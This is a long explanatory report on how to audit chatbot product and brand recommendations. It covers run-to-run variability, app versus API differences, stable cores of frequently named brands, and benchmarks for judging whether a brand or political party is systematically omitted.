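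Vikati and Ong found lower agreement when ChatGPT searched, but this doesn't show that searching caused the difference, because ChatGPT chose when to search. A better test would run the same questions with search on and off and compare how much the lists vary.

An auditor can remove variation due to search by switching search off, which some APIs allow, or by pasting the same pages into every request. Monaco and colleagues used the second method in a second experiment, in which models ranked five product pages. With either method, the results no longer describe a chatbot that finds its own pages. On a consumer website, an auditor usually has to let the search vary and average the results over repeated runs.

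### Who is asking, and from where

Memory and custom instructions work much like extra words in the question. Monaco and colleagues tested something similar by placing three sentences about a buyer before each question. When the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible, at least one search query contained a word about price in 86% to 96% of runs for fashion and beauty, sport and travel, compared with 25% to 46% without a description. Sources also overlapped less between answers for different buyers than between answers for the same buyer, with Jaccard similarity 0.07 to 0.08 lower. Stored memory is usually less direct than a statement of someone's budget, and much of it is irrelevant to the purchase. The study therefore shows that personal information can change a search, but not how much ChatGPT's memory changes a typical list of brands.

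An auditor can remove the effect of memory by logging out and using a fresh browser profile. The results then show what an anonymous visitor sees, which may differ from what a regular user sees.

Location has a small effect on average. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching between Germany and the United States lowered rank-biased overlap by 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.04 for Gemini and 0.01 for Perplexity, after subtracting the normal variation between runs. But the drop exceeded 0.10 on at least one chatbot for 34 of the 200 questions. When the researchers shuffled the country labels at random, no drop was that large, so these differences are unlikely to be chance. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that changing location reduced the similarity of the sources in Google's results and in AI Overviews by only 0.01 to 0.02, and that the type of device mattered more. Auditors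 can hold location and device fixed, and clearly should for questions about local shops or services.

A company may also send requests to different models, depending on the user's subscription, the question or how busy its servers are. This practice, called routing, is hard to observe on a consumer website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the logged-out ChatGPT site didn't show which model had answered. The chatbot named a model when they asked, but they had no way to check whether the name was correct.

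Busch-Geertsema and colleagues obtained model labels for ChatGPT and Gemini. All but four of the 20,000 ChatGPT records had the same label, so switching between labelled models can't explain why its lists varied. For Gemini, pairs of answers with different labels were slightly more alike than pairs with the same label (0.705 against 0.685), the opposite of what we would expect if routing caused instability. But a label may not reflect every change to the underlying system, and the test covered only logged-out use. The idea that routing makes lists less stable for subscribers is still a guess based on how the systems work.

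### Updates to the model

Through an API, an auditor can often request a particular version of a model, which prevents some of the changes that updates bring over weeks or months. Żatuchin warns that a company can still change its batching, routing, safety filters or numerical precision without changing the version name. Żatuchin also cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed between versions. Brand lists probably change between versions too, but this research didn't measure those changes.

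Updates can't account for most of the variation between runs minutes apart. In the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, the median time to collect all 50 answers to a question was under seven minutes for each chatbot. Answers further apart in time were no less alike than answers close together (correlations between −0.002 and 0.009). The researchers make no claim about longer periods. To study those, an auditor would need to repeat the questions on several dates and test for drift.

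### Apps and programming interfaces

An API gives an auditor more control over most of these causes than a consumer app does.

| Cause | Consumer app | API | Evidence for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Average over runs | Fix the temperature where possible, then average over runs | Inferred from the formula |
| Rounding and batching | Average over runs | Average over runs; only those who host the model can switch it off | Inferred from tests on other text |
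| Web search | Average over runs | Switch off or supply fixed pages | Measured, but only as a correlation |
| Memory | Switch off by logging out | Absent unless the auditor adds it | Inferred from tests with written descriptions |
| Location | Hold fixed | Hold fixed where the API allows | Measured; small on average |
| Routing | Average over runs | Choose a model, though hidden routing may remain | Measured for logged-out use; no consistent effect |
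| Model updates | Record dates and repeat | Request a fixed version, though hidden changes may remain | Inferred for longer periods |

This control is less useful if the API gives different answers from the ones shoppers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted each question to the ChatGPT or Gemini website, captured the answer, and a fraction of a second later submitted the same question to that company's API. On average, the two answers shared 12.0% of their source websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. In 61% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43% of the Gemini pairs, the two answers shared none.

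Part of that gap is the ordinary variation between runs. Repeats on the ChatGPT website shared 26.0% of their sources, and repeats through its API shared 37.9%. For Gemini, the figures were 29.8% and 43.0%. The overlap between website and API was lower than the average of these two figures by about 20 percentage points for ChatGPT and 22 for Gemini. The passage of time can't explain this difference, because the repeats were typically hours apart while the website and API requests were almost simultaneous.

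The comparison covers cited sources, not recommended products, so it doesn't show how much the brand lists differ. There is some reason to expect a difference, because ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while its website cited more technology magazines, and a manufacturer's page is likely to favour its own products. The researchers couldn't confirm that the website and the API used the same model, so the gap in sources may partly reflect a difference between models.

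Auditors making claims about what shoppers see should therefore collect at least some runs from the app itself and check whether the brand's inclusion rate is similar there.

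## What stays the same when the lists change?

Although a chatbot's list changes from run to run, a few brands appear in most versions. In Search Engine Land, Mike Sonders describes a 2026 test in which he asked ChatGPT 12 questions about business software 100 times each. On average, an answer named about 10 brands, and the 100 answers to a question named about 44 different brands in total. Only about five of those 44 appeared in at least 80% of the answers.

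### The Sonders test

Sonders used the free version of ChatGPT on its public website without logging in. He sent each of the 1,200 requests from a different IP address to imitate 1,200 people. If the addresses were in different places, location may have added some variation.

Results differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. One question produced 95 different brands over its 100 runs, and the average answer listed from 6 to 15 brands, depending on the question.

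Half the questions concerned crowded categories, such as accounting software, and half concerned niche ones, such as security software that looks for unusual behaviour by a company's users. Answers were about equally long in both, but the crowded categories produced about twice as many different brands per 100 runs. With an overall average of 44, that implies about 59 brands in a crowded category and 29 in a niche one. Brands that appeared in at least 80% of answers made up 7% of the total in crowded categories (roughly four brands) and 21% in niche ones (roughly six). The percentages differ threefold mostly because crowded categories had more rarely named brands.

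Part of the contrast also follows from how Sonders chose the categories. He runs a tracking company, Contender, and picked the crowded and niche categories from its database, which records how many brands ChatGPT associates with each of 1,775 kinds of software. The crowded categories were therefore bound to produce many brands. The number of regular names is more informative, because he didn't use it to choose the categories.

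Sonders also compared simple questions with detailed ones. For example, one simple question was "What's the best accounting software?", and the detailed version asked on behalf of a head of finance who needs accurate and compliant financial reports. The detailed questions still produced about 42 brands per 100 runs, against 46 for the simple ones, although he had expected the extra detail to narrow the range of brands. In some categories the detailed questions produced more brands than the simple ones, but they made it somewhat harder for a brand to reach the 80% mark.

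Sonders suspects that ChatGPT has too little information about most brands to match them to a particular buyer. He also concedes that his detailed questions may not have been much narrower than the simple ones. Six questions of each kind are too few to settle this.

The total of 44 brands depends on the number of runs, so it doesn't measure how many brands ChatGPT could name. A brand with an inclusion rate of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, and a brand with a rate of 0.1% has a 10% chance. Another hundred runs would probably add new names, and the five regulars would then make up a smaller share of the total even if they appeared just as often.

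### How steady rates produce lists that don't repeat

Sonders doesn't say how often two of his lists matched, but inclusion rates like his allow an estimate. Two runs agree about a brand with inclusion rate $r$ if both name it, which has probability $r^2$, or if both leave it out, which has probability $(1-r)^2$. If brands enter a list independently of one another, the probability that two runs name exactly the same set is the product of these sums over all brands:

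$$P(\text{same set}) = \prod_i \left[r_i^2 + (1-r_i)^2\right]$$

Suppose five brands have inclusion rates of 90%. They fill 4.5 places in an average list of ten, which leaves 5.5 places for the other 39 brands, or a rate of about 14% each. The probability that two runs agree on all five regulars is $0.82^5$, or 0.37. The probability that they agree on all of the other 39 is $0.758^{39}$, or about 0.00002. Multiplying the two gives a probability of roughly 1 in 130,000 that the runs match. Even among 100 answers, which form 4,950 pairs, the chance of finding a match is less than 4%.

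Partial overlap is much more common. On average, two runs share 4.8 brands (the sum of $r_i^2$) and name 15.2 different brands between them. Dividing the first average by the second gives an approximate Jaccard similarity of 0.32. The five regulars account for most of the agreement between two lists, with a similarity of 0.82 by the same calculation, while the other 39 brands have a similarity of 0.08 and account for most of the change.

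Inclusion rates hardly change even when the lists do. For a brand with a true rate of 90%, the rate observed in another 100 answers would typically be off by about 3 percentage points.

The estimate of 0.32 is close to the 0.28 that Vikati and Ong measured for ChatGPT. The agreement is probably partly coincidence, since their lists were much shorter and consisted of products.

### Why brands don't enter independently

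The formula assumes that naming one brand has no effect on the chance of naming another. But a real answer has room for only a limited number of brands, so naming one leaves less room for the others. Suppose every list has exactly ten brands: the five regulars and five others chosen at random from the remaining 39. The regulars now appear in every list, so the lists overlap more than before. But there are 575,757 ways to choose the other five, so exact matches become about four times rarer.

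Some brands also tend to appear together, which makes matches more likely. If two brands each appear in half of all runs, independently of each other, two runs match on both brands with probability 1/4. If the two brands always appear together, that probability rises to 1/2.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, the study of brands in five industries, compared how often two brands appeared in the same answer with how often they would by chance, given the length of each answer and the number of answers that named each brand. Of 450 comparisons, which count each pair once in each direction, 31 showed brands appearing together more often than expected and 12 less often. Adyen and Stripe, which both process payments, appeared together more often than expected, while the consulting firms KPMG and BCG did so less often.

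Giving all 39 occasional brands the same rate is also unrealistic. The table shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. The average list has ten brands in every row but the last.

| Assumed brands | Chance that two runs match | Approximate Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at 90% and 39 at 14%, independent | 1 in 130,000 | 0.32 |
| 5 at 90%, 7 at 50% and 32 at 6%, independent | 1 in 19,000 | 0.42 |
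| 5 in every list, plus a random 5 of the other 39 | 1 in 575,757 | 0.39 |
| A random 10 of 44 | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.13 |
| 5 at 85% and no others, independent | 1 in 4 | 0.74 |

The figure of 1 in 130,000 is therefore only a rough guide to ChatGPT's exact-match rate. The table also shows that exact matches are a poor measure of stability. The list with a permanent core of five has a higher Jaccard similarity than the list in the first row but repeats less often.

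The last row may explain an apparent exception. Detailed asked ChatGPT five questions more than 100 times each on the ChatGPT website. It reports that 23% of answers contained exactly the same brands and 7% had them in the same order. Its author works for Ahrefs, another company that tracks chatbot answers. If 23% is the share of pairs of answers that contain the same brands, five brands that each appear in 85% of answers would produce it, provided no other brands appear.

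Detailed only counts brands that the answer recommends separately, not those that share a sentence with other companies. This probably removes many that appear only occasionally. Accounting software also raises the average a lot, because Sonders found six regulars there (QuickBooks, Xero, Wave, FreshBooks, Zoho and Sage). In some of the other categories, no list appeared twice in the same order.

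### Brand shares in separate runs

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* tests on a larger scale whether inclusion rates hold steady. Its author, Żatuchin, put 250 questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro through their APIs, asking each question five times in February 2026 and five times in September. The study tracked fifty brands, ten in each of five industries.

In February, the average Jaccard similarity between two runs of a question was 0.84 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and 0.79 for Perplexity, the only one of the three that searched the web. The supplement shows that these scores compare single answers, with ten pairs for each question, so the high scores don't result from pooling several answers before comparing them.

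A more likely reason is that the software searched only for the fifty tracked brands, so changes among other brands couldn't lower the score. In the example with 44 brands, an auditor who tracked only the five regulars would get a Jaccard similarity of 0.82, which is within the study's range, from the same lists that score 0.32 in full. Żatuchin took the tracked brands largely from each industry's revenue leaders, which are more likely than most brands to be regulars.

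For 19 questions, no tracked brand appeared in half or more of the answers, so Żatuchin had a language model list all the brands in those answers. The model found 11 to 72 brands per question (median 29) in at most 15 answers. Nobody had yet checked its lists by hand. Despite this variety, most of the 19 questions had a brand that appeared regularly but wasn't on the tracked list. Instacart appeared in all 15 answers about the best quick-delivery app, and Follow Up Boss appeared in all 15 about customer software for estate agents.

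The study probably also raised the similarity by setting a low temperature of 0.3 and by naming the brands to compare in 49 of its 250 questions.

The study also measured each brand's share, which is its average inclusion rate over the 50 questions about its industry. Żatuchin calculated the shares from three of the five runs and again from the other two. Across the 50 brands, the two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.998.

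This correlation would be almost perfect even if individual lists changed a great deal, because each share is an average over many answers and the shares differ widely between brands. Even in the smaller group, each share averages up to 300 answers (50 questions, three models and two runs). If a brand had a 50% chance of appearing in each of those answers, its share would still typically be within about 3 points of 50%. The differences between brands were often much larger. Deloitte's share was 75%, for example, while that of Bolt Market, a grocery service, was under 4%.

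For any single question, a tracked brand usually appeared in most of the answers or in none. Of the 2,500 pairs of a brand and a question, 1,433 had no appearances, 472 had the brand in at least 80% of answers, and only about a quarter lay in between. Shopify, for example, had a share of 32%, but it appeared in at least 80% of the answers to 15 e-commerce questions, in none of the answers to 28, and at rates in between for only seven. Its share is therefore a poor guide to how often it appears in answers to a particular question. Some of the middling rates may reflect disagreement between models, since one model could name a brand every time and the other two never.

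The ranking of brands by share changed little over the seven months from February to September (rank correlation 0.994), and each industry kept the same leading brand. The most frequently named brand was the same in both months for 92% of questions with Gemini, 86% with GPT-5.2 and 74% with Perplexity. Perplexity's lower figure could reflect changes in the web pages it found, but Żatuchin can't rule out a change in its search settings.

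### Random lists or a stable core?

Search Engine Land concluded from the SparkToro test that recommendation lists are "inherently random". Taken literally, this would mean that every suitable brand has about the same chance of appearing. Alternatively, each question may have a stable core of brands that nearly always appear, plus others that change from run to run. Long lists would almost never repeat exactly in either case, so the rarity of exact matches isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

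The two accounts imply different inclusion rates. If all 44 brands in a typical Sonders question had equal chances, each would appear in about 23% of answers. The luckiest would probably appear in about a third of the 100 answers, and none would come near 80%, yet on average about five brands per question did. SparkToro's data are just as hard to reconcile with equal chances, since City of Hope appeared in 97% of ChatGPT's answers about cancer care.

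The core of a list should also persist over time. In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, Żatuchin (2026) tested this by putting 54 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro on several dates between September and November 2026. The questions, in English, Estonian and Finnish, covered customer management software, online shop platforms and project management tools. Gemini answered each question three times per date, and Żatuchin tracked four brands per question, for a total of 216 brand-question pairs.

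In about 200 of the 216 combinations, either all three answers named the brand or none did. The average inclusion rate was 38%. If every brand had that chance of appearing in each answer, the three answers would have agreed in only about 63 combinations.

Of the unanimous combinations, 97.5% still had the same result after eight hours, and 95.5% did after a month. None switched from always appearing to never appearing, or the reverse. Most changes involved brands that appeared only some of the time. ClickUp, for instance, fell from 69% of the answers about project management in October to 59% in November, but that is only about five answers out of 54 and could easily be chance.

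Żatuchin also used earlier answers to forecast which brands would appear in later ones, and scored the forecasts by their average squared error. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Forecasts based on how often a brand appeared across all the questions in its category scored 0.100 after a month, while those based on how often it appeared for the specific question scored 0.027. A brand's place in the core therefore depends on the question, as it does for Shopify.

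Żatuchin set the temperature to 1, so a low temperature can't explain these results. But Żatuchin asked for up to five products, which may have kept the lists steadier than open-ended questions would. The study tracked only twelve brands, so it can't show how much the rest of each list changed.

Gemini almost never searched the web in these runs. When Żatuchin instructed it to search, 100 of 162 answers showed search activity, and the forecast error roughly doubled to 0.056. Brands were still much more predictable than if all had equal chances, but users of chatbots that search often may see a less stable core of brands.

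The core can also differ between languages. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked three models for their top five brands in each of four types of skincare product, between 5 and 30 times per model and language. The established brands it tracked, CeraVe, Paula's Choice and EltaMD, appeared in every English list. In Chinese, EltaMD's inclusion rate ranged from 0% to 20%, and CeraVe's from 33% to 100%. The researchers had chosen these brands as likely market leaders, so the 100% rates in English aren't typical of brands in general, and the low rates in Chinese are more striking.

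Overall, the data clearly favour a stable core of names with a changing remainder over an equal chance for every name. The size of the core depends on the question. In SparkToro's data on men's fashion accounts, even the most frequent name appeared in fewer than half of the answers, so that question had no core by the 80% standard.

There is also no sharp boundary between the core and the remainder. In Sonders's crowded categories, 72% of brands appeared in fewer than 20% of answers and 7% appeared in at least 80%. The other 21%, about twelve brands per question, fell in between. If brands in the most common group appear in 90% of answers on average and those in the rarest group in 5%, these twelve fill about four of the ten places in a typical answer, roughly as many as the most common group does.

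## Does a missing brand mean the chatbot systematically leaves it out?

A brand outside the stable core may appear in one answer in five, one in a hundred, or none, and a handful of runs is too few to tell these cases apart. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot one question about headphones five times, and four brands appear in none of the answers. The auditor then asks the same question another 100 times, and tries four other wordings of the same need 100 times each. The invented results below show how much the four brands could differ.

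| Brand | First 5 runs | 100 more runs, same wording | 400 runs, four other wordings | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 82 | Missed by chance |
| B | 0 | 3 | 11 | Low but real inclusion rate |
| C | 0 | 0 | 130 | Absent under one wording, named under others |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | Absent under every wording tried |

Brand A appears in about 20% of runs, so the probability that five runs in a row all miss it is $0.8^5$, or 33%. A third of auditors who stopped after five runs would wrongly suspect a systematic omission. The probability falls to 11% after ten runs and 1% after twenty.

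An auditor is even more likely to mistake chance for systematic omission when they pick the brand after reading the answers. If ten brands each have a 20% chance of appearing in a run, independently of one another, an average of 3.3 brands will not appear in any of five runs, and an auditor looking for a missing brand has a 98% chance of finding at least one. The auditor can avoid this problem by naming the brand beforehand or by testing the suspicion on new runs.

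Brand B, which the chatbot names in 3% of runs, will be missing from all of five runs 86% of the time and from all of thirty runs 40% of the time. A single appearance is enough to disprove the claim that the chatbot never names B, although for a shopper who asks once, 3% is hardly different from never. Whether such a low rate is unusual depends on how many options are competing for a place on the list. It would be ordinary for a science fiction novel competing with 200 others for ten places, but odd for one of six cloud providers.

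Whether Brand C is missing depends on how the auditor words the question. Leaving a brand out can be sensible, as when a maker of luxury headphones doesn't appear in answers about cheap ones.

Systematic omission usually means an inclusion rate that stays at or near zero over repeated runs and reasonable wordings, and only brand D fits that definition. A rate below another stated benchmark can also qualify, and a benchmark of 10%, for example, would add brand B. A wording is reasonable if it names no brand and could plausibly come from a customer whom the brand would suit. No auditor can try every reasonable wording, since SparkToro's panel alone produced 142 versions of one request. The claim therefore always rests on a sample of wordings, which the auditor should choose before seeing any answers.

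### Established brands that no model named

Brand D never appears in the answers, so an auditor needs a reference set to find it. This is a list, drawn up from other sources, of the brands that a chatbot could reasonably name. Malthouse and colleagues built one for each of five categories: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They took the major competitors from BrandZ, a set of brand surveys by the research firm Kantar, and from market-share data published by Statista. They then added brands that language models had named in trial runs.

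The added brands make the reference sets slightly less independent, but they can't hide an omission, because the outside sources had already supplied the established names. A more serious limit is that if a small manufacturer was missing from BrandZ, Statista and the trial runs, its omission would go undetected.

A reference set can also create false omissions if it includes brands that don't belong. The BrandZ data cover broad categories such as power tools and apparel, but the questions were about drills and hiking jackets. A company can be strong in apparel without being an obvious choice for a hiking jacket. The data for drills were also old, with BrandZ figures from 2022 and a market-share survey from 2017. Before calling a brand omitted, an auditor should check that it currently sells the product in the country concerned. The same check catches wrong inclusions. For example, a written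 answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cites a news report about a voting aid that recommended parties that weren't standing.

Malthouse and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, all with web search off. The prompt said only what the user was looking for, such as a cordless drill, and asked for up to five brand names in a fixed format. Each model answered 40 times per category, which gave 240 lists per category and 1,200 in total. The researchers merged spelling variants and product lines into brands before counting.

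Many well-known brands appeared in none of the 240 lists for their category:

- **Hiking jackets:** L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer and REI Co-op
- **Cordless drills:** Craftsman and Black+Decker
- **Coffee makers:** Braun and Philips
- **Cat food:** Freshpet
- **Cruises:** Virgin Voyages and Regent Seven Seas

Chance is not a credible explanation for these zeros. Even a brand that every model named in only 2% of its answers would have less than a 1% chance of being missing from all 240 lists. The evidence about any single model is weaker, because a brand it named in 2% of its answers would have about a 45% chance of being missing from all 40 of its runs.

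The limit of five brands matters more than chance here. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi filled all five places in every list of drills, so only their order could vary, and every other drill maker had a rate of zero. The data would be the same whether the model would have put Craftsman sixth or would never name it. A prompt that allowed ten brands, about the average number that ChatGPT named in Sonders's open-ended software questions, could have distinguished these two cases.

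Five brands also appeared every time in cat food (Purina, Royal Canin, Hill's, Blue Buffalo and IAMS) and, according to the paper, in cruises (Royal Caribbean, Carnival, Viking, Norwegian and Princess). The cruise figures can't all be exact. Disney Cruise Line has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.015, which would require 18 appearances in the 240 lists if it always came fifth. Any list that included Disney must have left out at least one of the other five. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the brands with no appearances.

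Malthouse and colleagues report no such fixed group for hiking jackets or coffee makers. If some places on those lists did vary between runs, the absence of L.L.Bean or Braun is stronger evidence of systematic omission than the absence of Craftsman, because other brands filled those places and L.L.Bean and Braun did not.

### When the question describes a need

The prompt "I am looking for a hiking jacket" includes almost no information about the buyer. Malthouse and colleagues therefore also wrote 20 detailed scenarios per category and submitted each one twice to all six models, again producing 240 lists per category. In one scenario, a teacher who takes students on field trips wants a waterproof jacket that is tough, affordable and "practical, not trendy". In another, someone who builds things at weekends needs a drill good enough for home projects. None of the scenarios mentioned Craftsman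 or L.L.Bean, the two absent brands the researchers chose to follow.

| Type of question | Craftsman | L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| The brand's own positioning language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Craftsman is therefore absent under one wording and named under others. Concluding from the first 240 lists that these models leave Craftsman out would have been wrong for many of its likely customers. L.L.Bean appeared in 13 of the 240 detailed lists, so its rate is low but not zero.

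L.L.Bean rarely made the list, but it ranked fairly high when it did. Dividing its mean reciprocal rank (0.025) by its inclusion rate gives 0.46, close to the score for second place. The same calculation for Craftsman gives 0.31, closer to the score for third.

Craftsman's 35.4% is an average over 20 scenarios, and different patterns could produce it. Every model might have named Craftsman both times in about seven scenarios and never in the rest, which would mean that whether the brand appears depends on the buyer. Or the brand might have appeared in about a third of the lists for each scenario, which would make its appearance largely chance.

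The paper is also inconsistent about where these questions came from. Its results section describes them as drawn from the general library of 100 scenarios, while its limitations section describes a small set handwritten for the two brands. If the researchers wrote them with Craftsman and L.L.Bean in mind, both rates are probably higher than ordinary shoppers' questions would produce, which would make L.L.Bean's 5.4% more surprising.

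The last row of the table comes from what Malthouse and colleagues call diagnostic probes, questions that borrow language from the brands' own marketing. The researchers acknowledge that no ordinary shopper would phrase a request this way, so the high rates aren't evidence that shoppers will see the brands. The probes test one possible explanation for the earlier zeros, that the models had never learned what Craftsman or L.L.Bean stands for. The models had evidently learned enough to connect the marketing language with the right company, though what they had learned could still be incomplete or partly wrong.

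The paper tests only these two brands with all three kinds of question and describes the exercise as illustrative. Braun, Freshpet and the others might appear under some reasonable wordings, as Craftsman did, or they might be missing under all of them.

### Does instability make omission claims meaningless?

If a chatbot's lists almost never repeat, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can say what it leaves out. For claims that rest on one answer, or on five, this is right. It doesn't carry over to claims that rest on many runs. With $n$ independent runs, the probability that a brand with inclusion rate $r$ is missing from all of them is

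$$P(\text{never named}) = (1-r)^n.$$

The formula depends only on the brand's own rate and the number of runs, not on how much the rest of the list changes. Two of ChatGPT's lists in Sonders's test would almost never match, but a brand with a 20% rate would be missing from all 100 runs only about once in 5 billion repeats of the test.

A brand's persistent absence can be stronger evidence of systematic omission when the lists change from run to run. When 100 answers about software name 44 different suppliers, many of them only once or twice, and a leading supplier is not among them, limited space is a poor explanation. It could fully explain why a brand is missing from the lists of drills, which were the same in every run.

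Instability limits how precise the claim can be. Forty runs without a brand are about 7,500 times as likely if the chatbot never names it as if it names it in 20% of runs, but only 3.4 times as likely as if it names it in 3%. An auditor can therefore rule out a 20% rate, as with brand A, fairly quickly, but needs many more runs to rule out a 3% rate, as with brand B.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they may not be. If a chatbot retrieves the same web pages for every run on one afternoon, a brand that those pages don't mention may be missing from every answer that afternoon, then return when the search results change.

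### What should an inclusion rate be compared with?

Unless a brand's rate is practically zero, judging whether a chatbot systematically leaves it out requires a benchmark for how often it should appear. For *As AI becomes a gatekeeper, can India Inc influence what it recommends?*, Business Standard put five wordings in each of five categories to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each, and collected 375 answers. Apollo Hospitals appeared in 68 of the 75 answers about private hospitals, and HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank appeared in all 75 about private banks. These counts are solid and cover more than one wording, but without a benchmark we can't tell whether other hospitals and banks appeared too rarely.

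**Equal chance** is the easiest benchmark to calculate. Malthouse and colleagues analysed 82 brands in five categories, about 16 per category. If each brand had an equal chance of taking one of five places, it would appear in about 30% of lists. The brands that never appeared are far below that, so the lists are clearly not random draws from the reference set. But hardly anyone thinks a good adviser should choose at random, so a rate below 30% is not a problem by itself.

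Market share seems a more realistic benchmark. *AI chatbots don't recommend insurers in proportion to their market share* (Recamara, 2026) covers a study that applied it to insurance. Market shares add up to 100%, but inclusion rates add up to the average length of the list (500% for lists of five), so the figure to compare with a brand's market share is its share of all mentions. A brand that appears in 10% of lists of five has 2% of the mentions. The two shares still can't match perfectly, because a brand that appears at most once in each list of five can't have more than 20% of the mentions, even if it has 40% of the market.

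This five-brand limit makes it harder to apply the distinction that *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* draws between amplification, where recommendations are more concentrated than the brands' sizes, and compression, where they are less concentrated. According to the paper, a brand's prominence in training text should push towards amplification and web search towards compression. In the drill lists, the five leaders each had exactly 20% of the mentions and the other brands had none. That is compression among the leaders and extreme amplification between them and the rest, but the limit would produce the compression whatever the model had learned.

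ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* reports that the marketing agency Fractl found that 85% of recommendations in 11,573 answers went to brands outside their industry's top five. That share doesn't by itself show that chatbots neglect the leading brands. If the answers named ten brands on average, at least half of the recommendations had to go to brands outside the top five, and each leader would still have appeared in about 30% of answers on average.

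A brand's size can also mean its fame rather than its sales, and the two can differ. Malthouse and colleagues compared their results with BrandZ's salience score, which measures how readily a brand comes to mind. Carnival (177) and Royal Caribbean (162) had the highest scores among cruise lines and did well in the lists. Viking (70) also did well, while Disney (111) almost never appeared. For drills and jackets, the models tended to prefer premium brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx to mass-market ones. The best predictor of a brand's mean reciprocal rank was how often people searched for it on Google. Disney's near-absence is an anomaly judged by salience, but may or may not be one judged by search interest.

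Market share is also a flawed standard of fairness, because a chatbot that met it would reproduce the existing market. It would almost never list a new company's product, even a good one.

**Quality** avoids that problem if someone has tested the products. The Australian consumer body CHOICE has tested household goods, and its article *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* compares the results with suggestions from ChatGPT and Meta AI in October 2024. ChatGPT highly recommended a Samsung robot vacuum that had scored 25% for picking up pet hair. Meta AI suggested a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed CHOICE's safety tests.

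CHOICE doesn't say how many times it asked each question. That hardly matters for its purpose, because one answer is enough to prove that a chatbot can recommend an unsafe cot. Testing whether a chatbot systematically leaves out safe cots would take many runs. CHOICE would have to start with its own best-rated cots and count how often each one appears.

A single score also doesn't fully capture a product's quality. One air fryer that ChatGPT recommended ranked in the middle overall but third-worst of 37 at cooking frozen chips. The makers of the bassinet and the cot disputed the safety results and pointed to other laboratories that had passed their products.

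**Fit to the need** means checking whether the chatbot names a brand when the question describes a buyer the brand suits. This is the most relevant of the four to a claim that omission harms shoppers, since a shopper loses nothing when a chatbot leaves out a drill that would have been a worse choice. It is also the hardest to measure. Malthouse and colleagues judged fit by the companies' intended positioning, but companies are hardly neutral about whom their products suit. Several other jackets may suit the teacher on field trips just as well as L.L.Bean's, and with only five places on the list, nobody knows how often L.L.Bean should have appeared.

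### A regulator's claim about missing parties

Fit is easier to establish for political parties, because their positions are public. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested whether chatbots would recommend the party that best matched a voter's views. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that some parties, including BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, almost never came up as the first choice, even when the user's input exactly matched their views. In over 56% of cases, the first choice was either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%.

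The regulator built voter profiles from the statements used by two established Dutch voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, so that each profile matched a particular party, and then asked the chatbots for a top three (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat with 200 profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025).

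The press release and the 2026 summary don't state how many times the regulator submitted each profile. The omission is not very damaging, because even if each chatbot received each profile only once, there would be 800 answers for every party. A party that came first in 20% of the answers to its own profiles would have about 160 first places, too many to describe as "almost never". The 200 profiles also act like 200 wordings of one need, though the wordings are probably quite similar. Repeats would matter for a claim about what a chatbot would tell one particular voter.

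Using equal numbers of profiles per party also provides a benchmark. With, say, 15 parties, a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would put PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 13% of cases. The observed share was 56%, more than four times as high. The benchmark depends on how the two voting aids record the parties' positions, but the regulator chose aids whose methods outsiders can check.

The public summaries are vague about the size and type of the omission, and "almost never" doesn't give a rate. The press release refers to first choices, while the 2026 summary says more broadly that chatbots almost never recommend parties in the political centre. A party that regularly came second or third would be absent by the press release's description but not by the summary's. Pooling results from four chatbots can also hide one that did much better than the others.

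Popularity doesn't fully explain the pattern. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe CDA as a small fringe party, but The Jakarta Post (2025) reported a week before the vote that the gap between PVV, which led the polls, and both GroenLinks-PvdA and CDA seemed to be narrowing. JA21, a fairly new party with less media coverage, received surprisingly many recommendations. CDA's near-absence therefore looks anomalous given its fit, and probably given its size too. This makes it stronger evidence of systematic omission than anything in the drill lists.

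### From omission to bias

The Jakarta Post reports that the regulator did not think the chatbots were deliberately biased and attributed their shortcomings to how they operate. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick the party that seems a safe choice for one end of the political spectrum, and may fail to separate parties with similar views. These are reasonable guesses, but he also said that outsiders can't determine why a chatbot gives a particular answer. If so, the test can't confirm his explanation or rule out intent.

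Many runs can establish bias in the sense of a consistent departure from a stated benchmark. In everyday use, the word also implies unfairness or a motive, which a count of appearances can't show, so not every repeated absence is proof of bias.

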